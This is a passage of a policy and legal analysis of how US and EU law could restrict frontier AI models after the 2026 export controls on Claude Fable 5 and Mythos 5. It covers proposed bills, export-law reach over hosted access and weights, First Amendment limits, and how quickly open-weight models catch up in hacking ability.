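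Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. It comes closest to formalizing what happened to GPT-5.6. An approval rule treats companies more equally than private letters do, and it catches a dangerous model before anyone depends on it. But it also delays every covered model, including the harmless ones, and the delay grows with the queue. If a new regulator took as long as the Bureau took on average to process an export licence in 2025, each release would be delayed by two months. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so it would have received approval for the first at about the time it applied for the second.

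The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could follow a model from early training and would be less likely to learn of a problem from an outside report days after launch. But evaluators who work for years beside the people they assess may become too friendly with them, a familiar problem in bank supervision. The draft would also make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so the rules would need to account for models much stronger than today's. In the 18 months before December 2026, the field went from models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced to one that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity.

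A developer's right to appeal would matter most under the MONITOR Act, since a refusal would stop a sale completely. Companies can normally ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision, and they could do the same with a new regulator unless Congress provided otherwise. The export control statute exempts most decisions under it from this kind of review, which leaves a company in Anthropic's position with narrower arguments. Moving the power out of export law could therefore give developers a better appeal even if the new statute did not mention appeals. A court case would still take longer than the 18 days the controls lasted, so a bill would also need a quick first review by someone other than the official who made the decision.

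### How to write an emergency power

Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possible override by Congress.

Notice before an order is the hardest detail to settle in advance. If a bypass opened a model's most dangerous abilities to everyone, two days' notice would give attackers time to use them. For a narrow bypass with minor results, the same delay would do almost no harm and might make an order unnecessary. A statute could require notice unless officials certify in writing that attackers could cause mass casualties in the meantime. A court or congressional committee could later check that specific, signed claim against the evidence.

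The June dispute over evidence depended on a test that takes hours, in which models that anyone can already use are given the same flaws. Officials should run that test before they restrict a model, or within a day or two of an emergency order, and show the developer the result. If the evidence is secret, officials could show it to a few of the company's staff with security clearances. Publishing at least a summary would also help other developers, who learned from the letter to Anthropic that they might be restricted next but not what to avoid. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that the Bureau could publish the technical features that worry it as a temporary entry on the control list, which would apply to every developer.

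The June controls were too broad for their stated purpose. Lutnick cited a risk from military intelligence services in a few countries, but the requirement covered every foreigner, including hospital staff in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Commerce could instead have asked Anthropic to block more cybersecurity requests while the company repaired its classifier, or to suspend accounts in the countries of concern, and it could have let Mythos's vetted users keep their access from the start. A bypass might also fool a stricter classifier, and a spy can use an account in another country, but these measures were still worth trying before a worldwide shutdown, at least once it was clear that weaker models could find the same flaws.

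The letter had no end date, so the controls would have continued if officials had done nothing. Anthropic had to negotiate an end to them without knowing what would satisfy officials, which put the government in a strong position to ask for commitments that went well beyond the reported bypass. An expiry date would put the burden of acting on the government. With a 14-day limit, the controls would have expired on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of organisations. To keep Fable 5 off the market for the remaining four days, he would have had to renew the order and give his reasons.

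## What legal powers reach models, hosted access and published weights?

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted two Claude models using laws that Congress wrote for goods, drawings and files sent to foreigners. A customer who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives a response, but the model stays on its server. Lawyers disagree about whether this is an export, and much of what the US government can do about AI without a new statute depends on whether it is.

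| What happens | Does US export law reach it? |
|---|---|
| A developer sends a model's weights to a company abroad | Yes, although no list entry now requires a licence for most buyers |
| An engineer abroad uses the model over the internet | Disputed; the Commerce Department's published opinions suggest not |
| A foreign student in Boston uses the model over the internet | Disputed, for partly different reasons |
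| The model gives a foreign user unpublished design data for a missile part | Probably |
| A developer publishes the weights | Not under the present rules |
| An American buys access at home and plans an attack | No |

### Weights, and the entry nobody enforced

Weights are the easiest of these to control because they are a file. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving a foreigner access to them would probably count as releasing technology. However, Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a 2016 rule under which storing encrypted technology on a foreign server is not an export if the encryption meets set standards and the company does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. The export takes place when the company gives someone abroad the key.

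The United States has written one control-list entry for model weights, 4E091. The Biden administration issued it on 13 January 2025 in a rule that also expanded controls on AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with an exception for companies based in close allies.

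Published weights stayed outside the regulations because officials judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. The entry also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if its training had passed 10^26 operations. Requiring a license for the weaker model would have achieved little once foreigners could download a stronger one. But the threshold then depended on the best open model available, so a company that published a very strong model would also have freed its competitors' weaker closed models from control.

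Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that Kessler had told officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and noted that nobody had ever enforced it.

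The regulations still contained an entry for model weights, 4E091, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he relied on other powers. Enforcing 4E091 could have stopped Anthropic from selling a copy of Fable 5's weights abroad, but it would not have stopped foreign customers from using the model, because they never received the weights.

Without their own control-list entry, unpublished weights most likely fall under EAR99, the residual class. A developer could then sell a copy to an ordinary company in most countries without a licence, as long as it knew of no prohibited user or use. Commercial caution probably does more than the law to prevent such sales, because the weights are a developer's most valuable asset.

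### The two grounds in the June letter

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act. Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will get them. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the Bureau has used "is-informed" letters increasingly often, and sent one to Nvidia as recently as 2025 about products bound for China.

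The Nvidia letter covered physical products and one destination, while Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in every country, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented on these grounds. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The best argument for a wide rule is that spies can buy through third countries, so a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade. That could justify controls wherever diversion is likely, but it hardly justifies them in every country.

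Section 4817 covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, including telling a single company that it needs a licence, so officials could impose a control by letter. But the power applies to technologies that officials have already identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Officials must also consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether it would slow the technology's spread.

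The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. S&P Global reported that Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review. Commerce could argue that the word "interim" lets it act first and finish the process later. A court might accept that for a few weeks in an emergency, though the argument would weaken the longer a control lasted. A proper review would have required Commerce to consider early on that a Chinese open-weight model could find the same software flaws.

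Before Lutnick's letter became public, an analysis in Lawfare called the likely legal framework at least "facially plausible". Harvard Law Review, which had the published letter, called its legal backing novel and uncertain. The second assessment is more useful because two of the letter's weakest points are its worldwide scope and its choice of section 744.22.

### Is a prompt an export?

Both grounds require an export, a re-export or a transfer. When Anthropic answers a user in another country, they apply only if sending the answer counts as sending the model abroad. When the user is a foreign student in Boston, they apply only if Anthropic "releases" technology or source code to the student, as the deemed export rule requires.

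In three advisory opinions, the Bureau had taken a narrow view of what cloud companies export:

- In 2009, it said that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create controlled data and then sends the data abroad.
- In 2011, it said that such a company doesn't need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network.
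- In 2014, it said that "there is no export of software" when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it.

The 2014 opinion is closest to the Fable case, because Fable's customers also used software they could not download. Latham & Watkins credits it with letting online software businesses grow without treating each customer's visit as a possible export. Each opinion addresses particular facts, and the Bureau never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. But all three were still on its website at the end of June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years.

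Harvard Law Review adds two arguments about the student in Boston. The first is that a Fable user never sees the weights, architecture or source code, and the Bureau explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The second is that the deemed export rule excludes compiled object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

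Commerce's best reply is that rivals can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse-engineering object code, a possibility that does not make object code a controlled release. The comparison is fair, although distillation may be much easier. Even if distillation does transfer part of a model, it takes so many answers that it would justify limits on bulk use more readily than a ban on a foreign student asking a single question.

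Anthropic could also have argued that Fable was exempt as published software, and Harvard Law Review considers this plausible. This argument looks weaker than the ones about release, because the exemption depends on letting people pass the software on freely, and nobody outside Anthropic had a copy.

If a prompt counts as an export, the rules affect much more than chatbots. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers to check internal tools that call a restricted model automatically, since a foreign employee might use one without knowing which model it runs on. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, that Commerce was concerned only with these models' offensive abilities. That reading would worry fewer companies, but Commerce would still need a legal basis for treating access as an export.

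Sanctions law would not have been an easy alternative. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### A bill to settle the question and a lawsuit that didn't

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce the power it assumed it had in June. It would let the Bureau regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary decides the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, after an earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024. The new bill was still pending at the end of June.

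As worded, the bill would cover the student in Boston if the server were in Virginia. It would not restrict anyone until the Bureau wrote rules specifying which items, users and uses need a licence. The Senate version mentions remote access to train models that could help someone design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations. That language is about renting computers to build a dangerous model, while the bill's general definition could also cover using a finished one.

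The bill makes it harder for the government to argue that the 2018 Act already covers remote access. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025) says that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. McCormick also said that the Bureau had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners train models on American chips remotely. Courts give limited weight to what legislators say about an older law while promoting a new one, but his statement is consistent with the Bureau's own opinions.

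Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable's output was protected informational material.

Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls and access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. The dismissal left the government's reading of the law untested. Commerce could send a similar letter again, and another customer could bring the same complaint. If each control ends within weeks, companies may keep losing access without a judge ruling on whether the government may take it away. American courts can sometimes hear a dispute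 that has ended if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate, but a plaintiff has to keep pursuing the case.

### A temporary entry on the control list

The Bureau could also have put the models in the 0Y521 series of temporary control-list entries. The Bureau can add an item to the series only if the Defense and State departments agree and the item offers a significant military or intelligence advantage or raises a foreign policy concern. An entry normally lasts one year, but the Bureau can renew it.

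The Bureau has already used the series for AI. In January 2020, it created an entry for software that helps users train a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry listed the software's technical features and required a licence to export it to any country except Canada. It covered any company's product with those features, but not ordinary mapping software.

A comparable entry for frontier models might describe a tested ability to break into well-defended industrial control systems. Publishing it, as Mayer Brown suggests, would also let Congress see what the Bureau had restricted. A precise technical description might tell attackers which abilities to look for, but a general one would reveal little that isn't already in developers' system cards.

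However, a 0Y521 entry could not settle whether hosted access is an export. It would control a model's weights from the day it took effect, but a developer could still argue that its hosted-access customers never received the weights. It also would not cover weights that were already published.

### Remote use of chips

The November 2026 rule restricts remote use of chips without classifying that use as an export. It requires a licence to export AI chips, or to transfer them within or between foreign countries, if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to certain companies. These companies are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

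"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to evade the limit by renting from several sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

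An operator abroad also needs a licence if it bought its chips for a permitted customer and later starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau is threatening an operator's future supply of chips without saying that the rental itself was illegal. Morrison Foerster nevertheless describes some of the Bureau's statements about earlier rentals as contestable.

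This method works best against operators abroad who depend on American chips. A data centre in Texas that buys from an American supplier has not exported anything, so the licence requirement does not clearly cover it, even if its customer is in Beijing. The Remote Access Security Act would address that gap more directly.

The chip rule could slow a rival state that wants to train its own dangerous model, and the Bureau lists improved weapons of mass destruction among the harms it wants to prevent. The rule would do almost nothing to stop a terrorist from using a finished model, because the terrorist needs only a tiny fraction of 760 chips and probably has no listed parent company.

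### When the answer is the controlled item

American law also controls certain information, regardless of who or what produced it. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover "technical data" needed to design, make or operate weapons on its list. The Commerce Department's dual-use rules cover technology required for listed civilian items. A model that gives a user in another country unpublished design data for a missile guidance system could therefore cause an illegal export, even if the model itself is not on any list.

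Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on the arms rules, tried models from four leading American developers on several categories of weapons. Without jailbreaks, every model produced information that probably counted as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so some may have been wrong. The test shows that the legal problem exists, but gives little evidence of how much the models would help a weapons maker.

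The exemption for published information will often cover developers, since models learn largely from public text. But a model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and giving that design to one customer does not publish it, so the exemption would not apply.

Who made the export is less certain. Just Security argues that the developer did, because it runs the model and decides who can use it. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so a developer might be liable even for an answer a user got with a jailbreak. A developer could cite the Bureau's 2009 opinion, in which the customer was responsible for exporting what it created with rented computing power. But that customer supplied its own knowledge, and here the model supplies it. The comparison probably fails when someone asks a short question and gets a complete design, and works better when an engineer uses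 the model to check their own calculations.

Complying would be very difficult because an expert may need hours to classify one document, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which a user can hide. Refusing every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing or sensitive biology would make the model useless to many honest engineers and scientists. Just Security recommends strict expectations for the most dangerous subjects and more flexibility elsewhere. It also recommends taking into account what foreign models can already do.

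For a mass-casualty threshold, controlling outputs has the advantage of targeting the dangerous help itself. It would work best for detailed weapons designs. But general advice that makes an attacker faster or more confident may contain no controlled data, and an American who gets a controlled answer in the United States has not received an export.

Developers also have to consider their own staff, because a foreign engineer at the company could get controlled data from an unreleased model, which may have weaker safeguards. The usual remedy is a technology control plan that includes staff screening, training, logs and audits. Defence contractors and university laboratories already use such plans.

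### Could the government stop a developer from publishing weights?

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A limit on publication has to apply before the upload. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the exemption for published weights an "effectively unsolvable" problem, partly because of constitutional protection for code. That is too pessimistic, because the exemption already excludes some encryption software and gun files. It is harder to say whether a similar exclusion for weights would survive in court.

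The First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech without strong reasons, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which require permission to speak. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in the 1990s because export rules required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that source code can be protected expression, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadlines and little court supervision. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

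Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In his case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may still regulate what the code does if the regulation passes "intermediate scrutiny". Under that test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Junger decision still stands, so it is a better guide than Bernstein to how a court would treat a functional file.

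*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that the First Amendment cases on source code do not cover weights, because people write source code partly for other people to read, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* makes a similar comparison and predicts that courts will apply a deferential test, often intermediate scrutiny.

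Another essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, so it would have to serve a compelling interest by narrow means. Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the weights, because a trillion numbers communicate almost nothing to a reader. The opposing argument is stronger for what a model writes, since people have a right to receive information as well as give it.

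The legal test a court applied might not decide the case, because preventing mass killing is a compelling interest by any standard. The dispute would be about evidence and scope. A ban on publishing every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would cover many that pose no such danger. The government could defend a narrower rule more easily if outside testers had shown that a particular model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The 2025 laboratory trial, which found no clear effect on the main measure, would give the government little support.

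The closest comparison to published weights is files for printable guns, which also matter mainly for what a machine does with them. In 2013, the State Department told a Texas group, Defense Distributed, to remove its designs from the internet, on the theory that posting them was an export. The group sued in 2015. In 2016, an appeals court cited national security in refusing to suspend the restriction while the case continued, but it did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

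*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. One of those rulings, in 2024, ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, so a judge who reached the question would decide independently whether "export" in the export statute covers publishing weights or answering a prompt.

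Because nobody knows whether weights are speech, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections from the start. The Supreme Court set the usual protections for licensing speech in a 1965 film censorship case, *Freedman v. Maryland*. The censor must decide quickly, any restraint before a court rules must be brief, and the government must go to court and prove its case. A licensing regime also needs clear written criteria, or officials could refuse permission to people they dislike.

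These protections would be a small burden on a regulator acting in good faith. They would make it harder to hold up a release for months, and Lutnick's June letter, which had no end date and no published criteria, would not have met most of them. The main difficulty is secret evidence, which a judge could examine privately with lawyers who have security clearances.

None of this would stop a foreign laboratory from publishing its own weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that many American start-ups use Chinese open models, which face no independent review before reaching the US market. A 2019 executive order that lets Commerce block technology from foreign adversaries fits these imports better than the export of Fable. But the order relies on the same emergency powers statute that protects informational materials, and an attacker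 could still download the weights if business use were banned.

### Sales between Americans

Export law applies only when a foreign country or a foreign person is involved, so it gave Lutnick no power over Anthropic's sales to an American in Ohio. Criminal law covers part of this gap. It is a crime to develop a biological weapon or to knowingly help someone with a terrorist attack, and an AI company's employee could be guilty of either. But a seller that offers a dangerous capability to the public, without knowing what a particular buyer intends, has usually committed no offence, and no federal statute requires it to check the buyer.

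Congress has filled this kind of gap before, passing the laws behind the select agent rules to control dangerous pathogens within the United States. An equivalent law for AI would have to define the capability, name a regulator and authorise it to block sales or require checks on customers. Among the proposals before Congress, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement comes closest to limiting domestic sales, because it would apply before release regardless of the buyer's nationality. Approving a model's release is different from approving its buyers, so a statute that allowed trusted access would also need rules for vetting buyers and handling appeals.

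A domestic law would also make export controls less important. Sellers required to verify every buyer of the most dangerous capabilities would check foreign buyers too, so officials could reserve nationality rules for cases where the concern was a rival state.

### What European law can reach

The European Union has the domestic power that the United States lacks. Its AI Act applies to any general-purpose model placed on the EU market, whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in 4E091, has "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

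The EU AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some duties, but not from those for models with systemic risk. If a developer fails to address a serious risk, the European Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would stop hosted access and further official downloads, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded. The Act leaves national security to the member states, so it is better suited to regulating products than to keeping a capability from a foreign army.

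The EU controls dual-use exports under a 2021 regulation that national authorities administer. The regulation defines exports to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. Whether this covers hosted access is unclear, as it is under the American rule, because a customer who receives only answers may not have received the software. The EU's common control list had no entry for model weights when the EU updated it in 2025, and the list does not cover software or technology already in the public domain.

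Like the American rules, the regulation has catch-all controls for items that may contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule. A French developer can normally let an Indian engineer in its Paris office work with its weights without an export licence, although separate rules cover technical assistance for weapons programmes. An order like Lutnick's would therefore be difficult to issue in Europe. The Commission could withdraw a dangerous model from every customer in the EU, but only under product law and after showing that the model posed a serious risk.

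## Do restrictions still help when weaker and open models catch up?

A restriction protects people only until competitors, at home or abroad, match the restricted model. Its value therefore depends on how long that takes and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### How a capability spreads

Cheaper training is the slowest way for weaker models to catch up. Chips do more calculation per dollar each year, and developers find training methods that need less calculation. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which scored higher than GPT-4 across a range of tests and took less than a sixth as much computing to train. Both computing estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

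*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more organisations can afford to train a model with a given capability. If the cost fell by two-thirds each year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four. The performance effect is that the richest developers can get a better model by still spending $100 million. These developers usually reach new capabilities first and can stay ahead while older ones spread.

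Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is faster. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude in October 2026. Anthropic now prevents customers from editing conversation history, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract.

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, so it can copy only what the stronger model will answer. This may be one reason why Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is weaker at hacking than at most other things. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. If so, safety classifiers slow the spread of a capability both by blocking attackers and by keeping dangerous answers out of rivals' training data. The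 idea is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3 came from distillation.

Anyone who stole the weights would face no lag. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, so terrorists would gain little at first. A criminal group might sell it or post it online.

Releasing a model openly spreads its capabilities furthest. A large open model still needs expensive hardware, but people can rent it by the hour, and smaller models need less. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier within a year or less. Running costs also vary widely by model. AISI estimates that one long simulated break-in costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

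### How long is the lag?

The latest estimate of open models' lag in hacking is six to seven months. Epoch AI published it on 16 October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its cyber index. The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. It also ran each one ten times on "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. For each open model, it then looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a model four months older on the short tasks and one nearly seven months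 older on the simulated network. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open models lagged the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch used a generous standard and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

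CAISI, the US government's testing body, tends to find longer gaps. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, while AISI found the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model comparable to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, four months older, in hacking.

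| Open model (2026) | What the test covered | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May | General ability | 4, or 6 on the stricter standard |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Any | Help with biological weapons | No separate estimate |

These figures may understate the true gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so nobody can include them in a comparison.

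A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models are closer in ability, because the frontier is moving faster. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities fell from eight months to 4.7. An eight-month lag at the older pace left open models behind by a factor of two, and a lag of five and a half months at the newer pace leaves them behind by a factor of about 2.3. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that the gap is fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". Defenders with the best model may therefore have as large an advantage over attackers as they did in 2025, but they have less time to use it.

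The lag also depends on what counts as matching a closed model. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tasks it never achieved full control of the target program, the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, only three months after Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten. An attacker can keep trying, and at a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance that one or more succeeds, at least against a weakly defended network where failed attempts set off no alarm.

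There is no comparable measurement for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* uses a lag of around four months, which matches Epoch's figure for general ability. For specialised tools, the one useful data point is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of molecules. An open competitor appeared after six months, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025–2026*. Many other biological tools were open from the start, so they have no lag. The gap could widen because companies are collecting laboratory data that they don't share, and NTI expects this to favour proprietary models (*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*).

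### What defenders can do with the time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lag before weaker and open models catch up an "adaptation buffer". During this limited period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner's argument depends on the difference between watching the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. The most advanced models always need the most computing, so a government can keep track of the few companies able to build them. A fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper every year. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

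She therefore favours delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities but doubts that anyone can prevent it indefinitely. Defenders can also gain time by forecasting a capability earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do. Pilz, Heim and Brown take a similar position and add that governments may need to intervene directly in the spread of particularly dangerous capabilities.

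An example shows how much a delay might help. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in software that 600 hospitals use, and engineers can patch it at 100 hospitals a month, so the work takes six months. If open models need eight months to match the restricted one, the engineers finish two months before attackers get the capability. If distillation cuts the lag to four months, 200 hospitals are still vulnerable when attackers get it.

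| Situation (illustrative) | Hospitals repaired when attackers catch up | Hospital-months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 1,800 |
| Lag of eight months | 600 | 0 |
| Lag of four months | 400 | 200 |
| Lag of four months, and engineers wait two months for access | 200 | 800 |

A hospital-month is one hospital left unrepaired for one month after attackers have caught up. If repairs proceed at a steady rate, the share of exposure that remains is (1 − L/D)², where L is the lag and D is the time the repairs take. With a four-month lag and six months of repairs, one-ninth remains. Even the shortened restriction therefore removes most of the exposure, and exposure is the measure that matters if criminals attack hospitals one at a time.

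It matters less if an attacker wants to hit every vulnerable hospital on the same day. A third of them would still be open to attack, probably including many small hospitals with few technicians. That share is the more important number for mass-casualty attacks.

The last row of the table shows the risk of slow licensing. If engineers wait two months for permission to use the model, exposure rises fourfold, even though attackers catch up on the same date. A restriction helps most when trusted defenders get access on the first day. But the June 2026 controls initially took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to repair software.

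Repairs can also help attackers. Firefox is open source, so its developers' repairs are public before users receive them in an update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used such repairs to build working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need enough time for every hospital to install a repair, which may be long after engineers have written it.

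### What could be done in time for biology?

Defences against a pandemic take much longer to develop than software repairs, which engineers can often write in days. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, among other measures. She offers these as a sketch because she isn't a biosecurity expert, but the list is useful because the measures take different amounts of time.

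During a six-month lag, a government could buy respirators from existing factories and might manage to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. It could not develop a universal flu vaccine in that time, since scientists have been attempting one for decades. A five-year drug programme would be only a tenth of the way through when the lag ended and would not yet protect anyone.

Even the quick measures have been slow. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner took this to mean that the adaptation buffer for that capability had already begun. A year later, in February 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would legally require DNA screening. NTI called the bill the period's most significant policy development.

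Her observation is partly encouraging because preparation can start before a model reaches the threshold. The need for materials and laboratory skill could delay a novice by additional months or years. But an expert team may already have both, so the lag may account for most of its remaining delay.

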